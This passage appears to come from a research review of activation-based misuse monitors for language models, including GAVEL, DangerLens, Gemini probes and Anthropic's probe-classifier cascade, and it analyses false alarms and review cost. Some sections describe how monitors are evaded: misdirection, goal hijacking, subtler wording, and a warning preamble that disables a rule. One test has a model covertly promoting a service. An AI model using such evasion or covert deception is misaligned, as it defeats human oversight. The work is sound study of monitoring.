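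These are weaknesses of one detector, and rules can also combine single directions. Lee and colleagues fitted separate condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, then combined them in rules such as "hate speech OR legal opinions". Using NOT, they could make a model refuse everything outside one subject, including subjects that weren't in the training data. The GAVEL comparison didn't include such rules, so it can't show whether GAVEL's advantage comes from combining concepts or from its neural network and much larger input.

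### How much do the rules add?

The activation classifier is a better comparison, because it reads the same attention outputs as GAVEL but is trained to recognise whole categories of misuse. Its average balanced accuracy was only 0.04 lower than GAVEL's, and nearly all of that gap came from two categories.

| Category | GAVEL | Activation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Elections | 0.98 | 0.75 |
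| Tax scams | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Malformed SQL | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Average of all except phishing and elections | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing and 12% of those related to elections. Its training data consisted of 9,000 misuse conversations and no harmless ones, so it learned to distinguish phishing from tax scams but not from advice about phishing. GAVEL didn't train on harmless conversations either, so the comparison is fair in that respect, and not needing such data is an advantage. But an operator who had related harmless conversations would use them, and in Schwarz's experiments training on matched pairs greatly improved a linear score. The comparison lacks a baseline that trains a classifier for each category on both misuse and related harmless conversations.

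GAVEL was also tailored to the test more than the methods it was compared with. Rozenfeld and colleagues chose the elements and wrote the rules with these nine categories in mind, and nine of the 23 elements, including "taxation" and "incorrect SQL syntax", appear in only one rule. GPT-4.1 wrote both the texts that trained the detectors and the conversations that tested them, so similar phrasing may have made the elements easier to recognise. GAVEL's false-positive rates also vary between experiments, at 0%, 2% and 9% for racism and 0%, 4% and 14% for online shopping scams.

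Ordinary conversations provide a check on this because they come from two existing collections, DialogueSum and UltraChat, and people other than the experimenters decided what was in DialogueSum. Rozenfeld and colleagues drew 1,000 conversations from the two.

| Monitor | UltraChat conversations flagged | DialogueSum conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| Activation classifier | 3% | 0% |
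| JBShield | 1% | 2% |
| CAST | 2% | 61% |

GAVEL raised more false alarms than the activation classifier on both sets, the reverse of the result on related conversations. Its rules may be the cause. "Create content AND electoral politics" is true of any article about an election, and writing articles is a common task for an assistant. None of the nine rules uses NOT, and the window covers the whole conversation, so additional text can only make an alarm more likely.

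The main promise of shared elements is that an operator can write a new rule without training a new detector. The published results don't test this directly. When Rozenfeld and colleagues extended GAVEL to existing safety benchmarks, an automated tool generated the elements as well as the rules. GAVEL detected 76% of phishing requests, 97% of political risks, 91% of racist statements and 98% of homophobic ones, but the results include no matching false-positive rates. A fairer test of reuse would be to have someone else write rules for new kinds of misuse with the original 23 elements.

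### Other languages, other models and disguised text

Four of the rules also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, although the training texts were in English. Detection rates ranged from 86% to 98%, and false-positive rates were at most 2%. For tax scams, the detection rate was higher in both languages (97% and 98%) than in English (86%). This is good evidence that the detectors don't depend on particular English words.

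GAVEL also did well on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4B, though smaller models sometimes gave noisier signals. The rules and the text of the training examples can be reused across models, but an operator still has to record new activations and train a new detector for each model.

Rozenfeld and colleagues then tried three ways of hiding misuse and compared GAVEL with GPT-4, which read the text with instructions on what to look for. Misdirection surrounds the harmful content with harmless chatter. Goal hijacking adds instructions that tell the monitoring model to ignore its task. In evasion, the attacker warns the model that a monitor is watching and asks it to use subtler language. The table shows the average share of misuse each monitor detected.

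| Conversation | GAVEL | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94% | 94% |
| Misdirection | 94% | 23% |
| Goal hijacking | 94% | 56% |
| Evasion | 95% | 84% |

These are only detection rates. GAVEL holds up under misdirection largely because an element stays present however much harmless text surrounds it. But the same property makes false positives more likely in long harmless conversations, and without false-positive rates for padded conversations we can't tell how much more likely. Goal hijacking is also an odd test for GAVEL, because its small network doesn't follow instructions. GPT-4 is an old model, and a recent one might be much harder to distract.

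The evasion test is the most informative, because it changes how the model expresses the harm. GAVEL did better than GPT-4 on average but worse on tax scams, where it caught 71% and GPT-4 caught 91%. But the attackers were trying to avoid suspicious wording and didn't know about the elements. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave attacks that suppress the elements themselves to future research. They expect such attacks to be difficult because removing the threat from a tax scam, for example, would weaken it.

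Another test is closer to the original argument for reading activations. The researchers told a model to promote a medical service covertly while appearing to give impartial advice. Their rule, "healthcare AND (being deceptive OR promoting) AND (build trust OR role playing)", required several new elements. GAVEL detected 72.8% of 250 such conversations and flagged one of 100 harmless ones, while GPT-4 detected 24.4% and flagged none. The monitored model's activations can reflect its secret instruction, whereas a judge that reads only the conversation has to infer it from advice that looks helpful.

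### A tax scam and its victim

GAVEL's tax-scam rule is short:

threaten AND taxation

Suppose a scammer sets up a model to call people and pose as a tax officer. It tells a woman that she owes back taxes and that the police will arrest her today unless she pays in gift cards. She later describes the call to her own AI assistant and asks whether it was genuine. The assistant repeats what the caller said, explains that this is a scam and advises her not to pay.

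The rule should fire in the first conversation but not in the second, where an interruption would cut off a victim who is getting help. The elements' labels specify the actor and often the target. "Threaten" is defined as something the monitored model does, and a "directive" as something it tells the user to do. If the detectors applied these definitions perfectly, the rule would classify both conversations correctly. But the rule receives only two entries and fires whenever both are 1, regardless of who made the threat.

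The detector for "threaten" probably hasn't learned who is speaking. Its training activations come from a model that is revising a threatening sentence and isn't threatening anybody itself. If anything, this is closer to what the woman's assistant does when it repeats the caller's words. No element covers reported threats, so the detector gets little training in distinguishing them from direct threats. If the monitor also scores the user's words, her description of the call alone could set off the alarm.

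Some variations show where the rule would probably go right and wrong.

| Conversation | Whose threat? | Should the rule fire? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model poses as a tax officer and threatens the user | the model's | yes | alarm |
| A victim describes the call and asks for advice | the caller's | no | false alarm if the detector reacts to the repeated threat |
| A victim wants help writing a statement for the police | the caller's | no | probably a false alarm, because the model is rewriting a threat |
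| A scammer wants a script for phone calls | the scammer's | yes | alarm |
| A user asks about a tax return and later wants lines for a villain in a play | a character's | no | false alarm, because both elements occur in the window |

The request for a script shows that ignoring roles can be useful. A detector that reacts to any threatening text would catch the scam, but one that follows the label strictly would miss it because the model isn't threatening its user. A role-based detector with a rule for threaten(agent: model, patient: user) would miss it for the same reason, and would need another rule for a user who plans to threaten someone else.

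In the play example, nothing connects the threat to the tax return except that they occur in the same conversation. A shorter window would help, but it would be more likely to miss a scam that builds up over many turns. Some errors are unrelated to binding. For example, the definition of "threaten" mentions legal and tax consequences, so an honest assistant that warns about penalties for filing late could trigger the rule.

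To protect victims, an operator might add an element for "describing a scam" and change the rule to "threaten AND taxation AND NOT describing a scam". This puts one more role distinction into a label, and it would probably work on the woman's conversation. But an element that appears once counts for the whole window, so a scammer could switch off the rule by having the model begin with a warning about fraudsters who impersonate tax officers.

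Binding the roles correctly would also be difficult. "You will be arrested unless you pay" doesn't name who is making the threat. The model makes it in the scam call, but in the police statement the user is quoting a caller. A role-based detector would have to handle such quotations and recognise that the "officer" and the model are the same speaker.

GAVEL wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations related to tax scams, so it doesn't flag every discussion of tax. How strongly this shows that it distinguishes scammers from their victims depends on how many of those conversations contain a reported threat. In a more direct test, the model would say threatening sentences to the user in one set of conversations and quote the same sentences from someone else in another.

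### Goals, means and safeguards

In *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), "role" instead means a concept's function in a harmful plan. *DANGERLENS* translates activations into words with the J-lens, the tool Dawlah and colleagues used to study role binding. It takes the 20 highest-ranked words at each of four points in the model's reply and has a language model label them. The labels include harmful goals, means of achieving them, recognition of the danger and safety controls. The main measure counts relevant words that name a goal or a means.

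They used it to compare two versions of Qwen1.5 models in three sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One version received only safety training, while the other first trained on 1,000 harmful examples and then received the same safety training. Both versions complied with fewer than 1% of harmful requests in HarmBench. After further training on 200 harmful examples, compliance in the 4-billion-parameter model rose to 33% for the version that had received only safety training and 45% for the version that had first trained on harmful examples.

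The internal difference before those extra examples was small. On average across the middle and later layers, the version with the harmful past had more goal and means words at all three sizes, but the largest gap was 0.106 words out of 20. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was reversed for cyber abuse and hate. In one example, the decoded words included "phishing" while the model refused a request, and the same word appeared in its harmful answer after further training. Yang and colleagues picked such examples after seeing the later answers, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

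These labels don't identify an agent or a patient. "Phishing" is labelled a means whether the user plans to phish an employee or an employee wants to avoid being phished, unless the labelling model distinguishes the two requests. That distinction would come from the request's text, because the labelling model receives the request and the decoded word but not the activation. A word that recurs under the same request keeps the same label, even if it was decoded from different layers. The method therefore doesn't show that activations encode a concept's function. Human annotators confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard words as concrete hazards, but they checked relevance, not the functional labels.

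DangerLens also isn't a run-time monitor. Yang and colleagues measured its count of goals and means during safe refusals, so an operator who used that count as an alarm would have to expect it to go off during them. The separate labels for recognition and safety controls might help with this, but they still wouldn't identify who intends to harm whom.

None of the systems discussed so far uses activations both to bind agents and patients to their roles and to classify harm from the result. Propositional probes can attach a country or an occupation to the right person, but they don't detect harm. GAVEL does, but from elements it doesn't bind together. A combined system would replace the single entry for "threaten" with a separate record for each threat, including who made it, to whom and about what. The records for the scammer and the victim would then differ even if the threat were worded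 identically.

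## Monitors in use: false alarms, running cost and what a reviewer can check

The activation monitors that large developers have described for production all reduce a request or conversation to a single score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that the findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a probe for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on live traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither paper describes a component that identifies who is doing what to whom.

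### Google DeepMind's probes

Kramár's team read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes score individual tokens and combine the scores into one number. How they do this matters a great deal because a Gemini prompt can contain a million tokens.

Suppose a harmful request takes up 200 tokens that each score 10, inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1. The average is about −0.998, almost the same as for the code alone, so a probe that averages will miss the request. A probe that takes the highest token score will find it, but a harmless prompt of that length has 900,000 chances to produce a stray high score. The researchers chose a compromise that takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result.

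The table shows some of their results. The researchers set all the thresholds on short inputs and, except where noted, trained the probes only on short inputs. For the disguised attacks, a language model hid each harmful request inside a story.

| Monitor | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless security questions flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
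| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 11.4% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe (learned weights for all tokens) | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.1% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| Sum of 20 highest-token scores | 82.1% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 38.5% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 6.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 14.1% | 20.7% |

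Training on long prompts solved the length problem too, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Nothing solved the problem of disguised attacks, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

By one estimate, running a probe takes less than one ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model classifier. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

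Kramár's team sometimes say their probes outperform the language models and sometimes call them "comparable". "Comparable" seems fairer, because in their main results the selected probe had a weighted error rate of 2.6%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.0%) and Pro (2.2%) but lower than the smaller Flash Lite (3.7%).

### A million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that matched the rates Llorente-Saguer measured for his tuned direction, 79.7% detection at 1% false positives, would raise about 80 true alarms and 10,000 false ones. About one alarm in 126 would be correct. At two minutes each, a reviewer would need about 336 hours to check them all.

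GAVEL flagged 8.8% of the ordinary conversations in UltraChat. At that rate, the same million requests would produce about 88,000 false alarms, which would take more than 2,900 hours to review. The two monitors' rates come from different tests, so they don't show that GAVEL is worse. Llorente-Saguer scored single benchmark requests and measured the detection rate with false positives set at 1%, while GAVEL's rate is for whole conversations. On DialogueSum, the other set of ordinary conversations, GAVEL flagged 0.8%, which would mean about 8,000 false alarms.

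For half the alarms to be right at 79.7% detection, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%. Few published tests could confirm a rate that low. Gao gives the smallest number *m* of independent harmless examples that can support a threshold with a false-positive rate below α, at 95% confidence:

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

Lowering α from 5% to 0.008% raises the number of examples needed from 59 to more than 37,000. Many of the tests on harmful requests use only a few hundred harmless items.

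Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If 100 of those million requests were harmful and the system caught them all, a fifth of its flags would be right. Nobody outside the company knows what share of the flags were right, and the 0.05% figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls the figure a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused.

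### Why a good probe can make a poor alarm

False alarms are harder to control when a monitor is used on an AI agent, which may take many steps in one task. Gao's monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 successful attacks at its 5% false-alarm limit. This is partly because the AUROC was calculated over individual attempts at a task, while the false-alarm limit applied to whole cases of ten attempts each. A false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the whole case.

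If the attempts were independent, a 5% false-alarm limit per case would leave only about 0.5% for each attempt. The threshold would then have to be among the highest scores of harmless attempts, and AUROC gives little information about performance there. A role-based detector that checked each event in a long task would face the same problem.

Gao found other ways for a threshold to go wrong. In one test, an agent worked in customer-management software, and only 23 kinds of harmless task were available for setting the threshold. Even a 10% limit requires 29, so his procedure set no threshold. The monitor's false-positive rate was zero only because it never raised an alarm.

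False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of task, which an overall rate doesn't show. In the test with the 38 attacks, a monitor that used only text had a false-positive rate of 2.7% at the 5% setting, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. Two alarms are too few to establish a pattern, but they show why an operator should look at each kind of task separately.

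Choosing the probe with the best AUROC may be a mistake. On a task that involved predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe to do well only at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81.1% of cases instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection much worse, so the result illustrates a possibility but doesn't support using the method generally.

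Activations can still improve alarms. On a test of high-stakes requests, adding them to a simple text classifier raised detection at the 5% setting from 37.8% to 64.2%. Gao had required 80% in advance.

### Screening everything, reading a little

Developers deal with false alarms mainly by monitoring in stages. A score that takes little compute screens all the traffic, and a classifier that takes more compute checks only the requests flagged in the first stage. Suppose the 80 true and 10,000 false alarms from the million requests go to a second classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. About 76 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, which a small team could review.

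That is optimistic, because harmless requests that the first stage wrongly flags are likely to be hard for the second stage to classify too. If the second stage flagged 20% of them, 2,000 false alarms would remain. The second stage also can't catch the 20 harmful requests that the first stage missed. Developers therefore set the first stage's threshold low and accept that it will flag many harmless requests.

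In Anthropic's system, a linear probe on the activations of every layer scores the conversation as Claude writes its reply. The probe smooths its score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token can't trigger it. When the score passes a threshold, a version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, fine-tuned as a classifier, reads the conversation. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

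Cunningham and colleagues ran this system as a shadow deployment for a month from December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a monitor normally scores real requests without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The table compares this system with three earlier ones. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got detailed harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

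| System | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

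The saving in computing is clear, since Anthropic puts the new system's overhead at roughly 1% when it guards Claude Opus 4. The evidence that the system is also the most robust is weaker. At the rate found for the pair of classifiers, we would expect about 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck. The new system also refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it.

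The probe and the classifier work well together because they make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, their scores agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers, and combining them let fewer attacks through than using either alone. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a linear probe could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

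The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. This fits the matched-pair results, in which frozen directions flagged most legitimate work on dangerous topics. These false alarms would be a serious fault in a monitor that refused requests by itself, but they are acceptable in a screening stage. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses an even broader first stage, a topic classifier that in one system only determines whether a conversation relates to biology.

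In Google DeepMind's version, the probe passes requests with very low scores and flags those with very high ones, while a language model checks those in between. One such combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap. The drawback is that the language model can't correct the probe's mistakes on requests with very high or very low scores. If a victim's account of a crime scores very high, the monitor flags it straight away, whereas Anthropic's system would send it to the classifier.

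A role-based detector could be the second stage in either design. It would then process thousands of requests instead of a million, and could clear requests from victims and analysts that the first stage had flagged. But it would miss any harm that the first stage scores as safe. For example, a request to open a colleague's medical file may contain no dangerous topic, so it might never reach the role-based detector, which could detect the harm.

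*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) puts the stages inside a single probe. The probe first computes an ordinary linear score. If that is inconclusive, it adds a term that multiplies pairs of activation coordinates, then one for triples, and so on up to groups of five. Stopping early often gave much the same accuracy as the full probe, with little more computation than a linear one. But across four models, the full probe improved on the linear probe's F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by at most 1.4 points out of 100. A probe needs to multiply pairs to judge, for example, whether people are opening their own files, but the researchers tested theirs on a general collection of harmful and harmless prompts, which doesn't isolate such cases.

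### What a reviewer receives

Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that her former partner will publish private photos of her unless she pays him, and asks for help with a reply. Three monitors raise a false alarm. The outputs in this table are invented.

| Monitor | Output | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 0.93 | Read the conversation and guess what raised the score |
| Rule over concepts | "threaten AND payment tools", with the words about photos and payment highlighted | Confirm that both are present, then work out who is threatening whom |
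| Proposition | threaten(agent: user, patient: former partner) | See that the conversation describes the opposite, and dismiss the alarm |

The proposition is wrong, but it is the most useful of the three because the reviewer can find the mistake in seconds. The rule is accurate but incomplete, and leaves the most important part of the check to the reviewer. However, a reviewer who has approved a hundred plausible propositions may stop checking them against the text. An experiment could measure this by giving reviewers the same alarms in all three forms, with some of the roles reversed, and comparing their speed and errors.

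Rozenfeld and colleagues can highlight the words behind an alarm because GAVEL assigns its elements to individual tokens. Single-score monitors can offer some of this too. Anthropic's probe produces a score at each token, so an operator could show a reviewer where the score rose, but not what to look for there.

### Are the labels faithful?

A label can describe a conversation correctly and still be wrong about what the model computed. This hardly matters in the case of the photos, because the reviewer can settle the question from the text. It matters much more when a model conceals what it is doing, as in GAVEL's test with covert advertising. If a monitor reports deceive(agent: model, patient: user) and the reply looks like ordinary advice, the reviewer has little evidence beyond the label.

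GAVEL's detector for "threaten" may respond to anything its training texts have in common, such as an urgent tone. The label "harmfulness" is no more reliable, since Llorente-Saguer found two very different directions that it could describe. High detection rates don't show that a label is correct, because a detector can be accurate while responding to something other than what its label names.

A better test is to change the part of the activation that the label describes and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped binding IDs in a model's activations, its answers about which person lives in which city swapped too. There is no such evidence yet for who is deceiving whom.

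A probe's score can be explained exactly if the explanation doesn't have to be readable. Oldfield and colleagues' probe scored a request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb at 18.11 after the linear and pairwise terms, and they could calculate how much every pair of coordinates had contributed. The largest contributions, such as that of coordinates 4830 and 2483, were 0.005 each, less than 0.03% of the total. This breakdown accurately describes the probe's arithmetic, but Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that people can't easily make sense of it. It also doesn't show that the model itself uses those pairs to judge harm.

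### Who writes and maintains the rules?

Rozenfeld and colleagues want companies and regulators to write and share rules, and provide a tool for this, GAVEL Studio. Writing a rule is easier than the rest of the work. Somebody also has to define the elements, produce hundreds of training texts for each, and check the finished rule on ordinary conversations.

Monitors need upkeep after launch. Duan found that fine-tuning a model often damages frozen probes, so the detectors behind a rule may stop working properly after an update even though the rule's wording hasn't changed. A role-based detector would need the same upkeep, and often local knowledge as well. For example, only the hospital can say which doctors may open which patients' files, and this may change daily.

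A monitor can be based on written rules without being built from separate concepts. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what Claude may help with. It permits help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic generates artificial conversations from these rules and trains its classifiers on them. Writing the constitution requires no knowledge of activations, but a classifier's score doesn't show which rule a conversation broke, and changing a rule means generating new data and retraining. With GAVEL, an operator can change a rule in seconds if the elements already exist, but won't know how many false alarms the new version raises until someone tests it.
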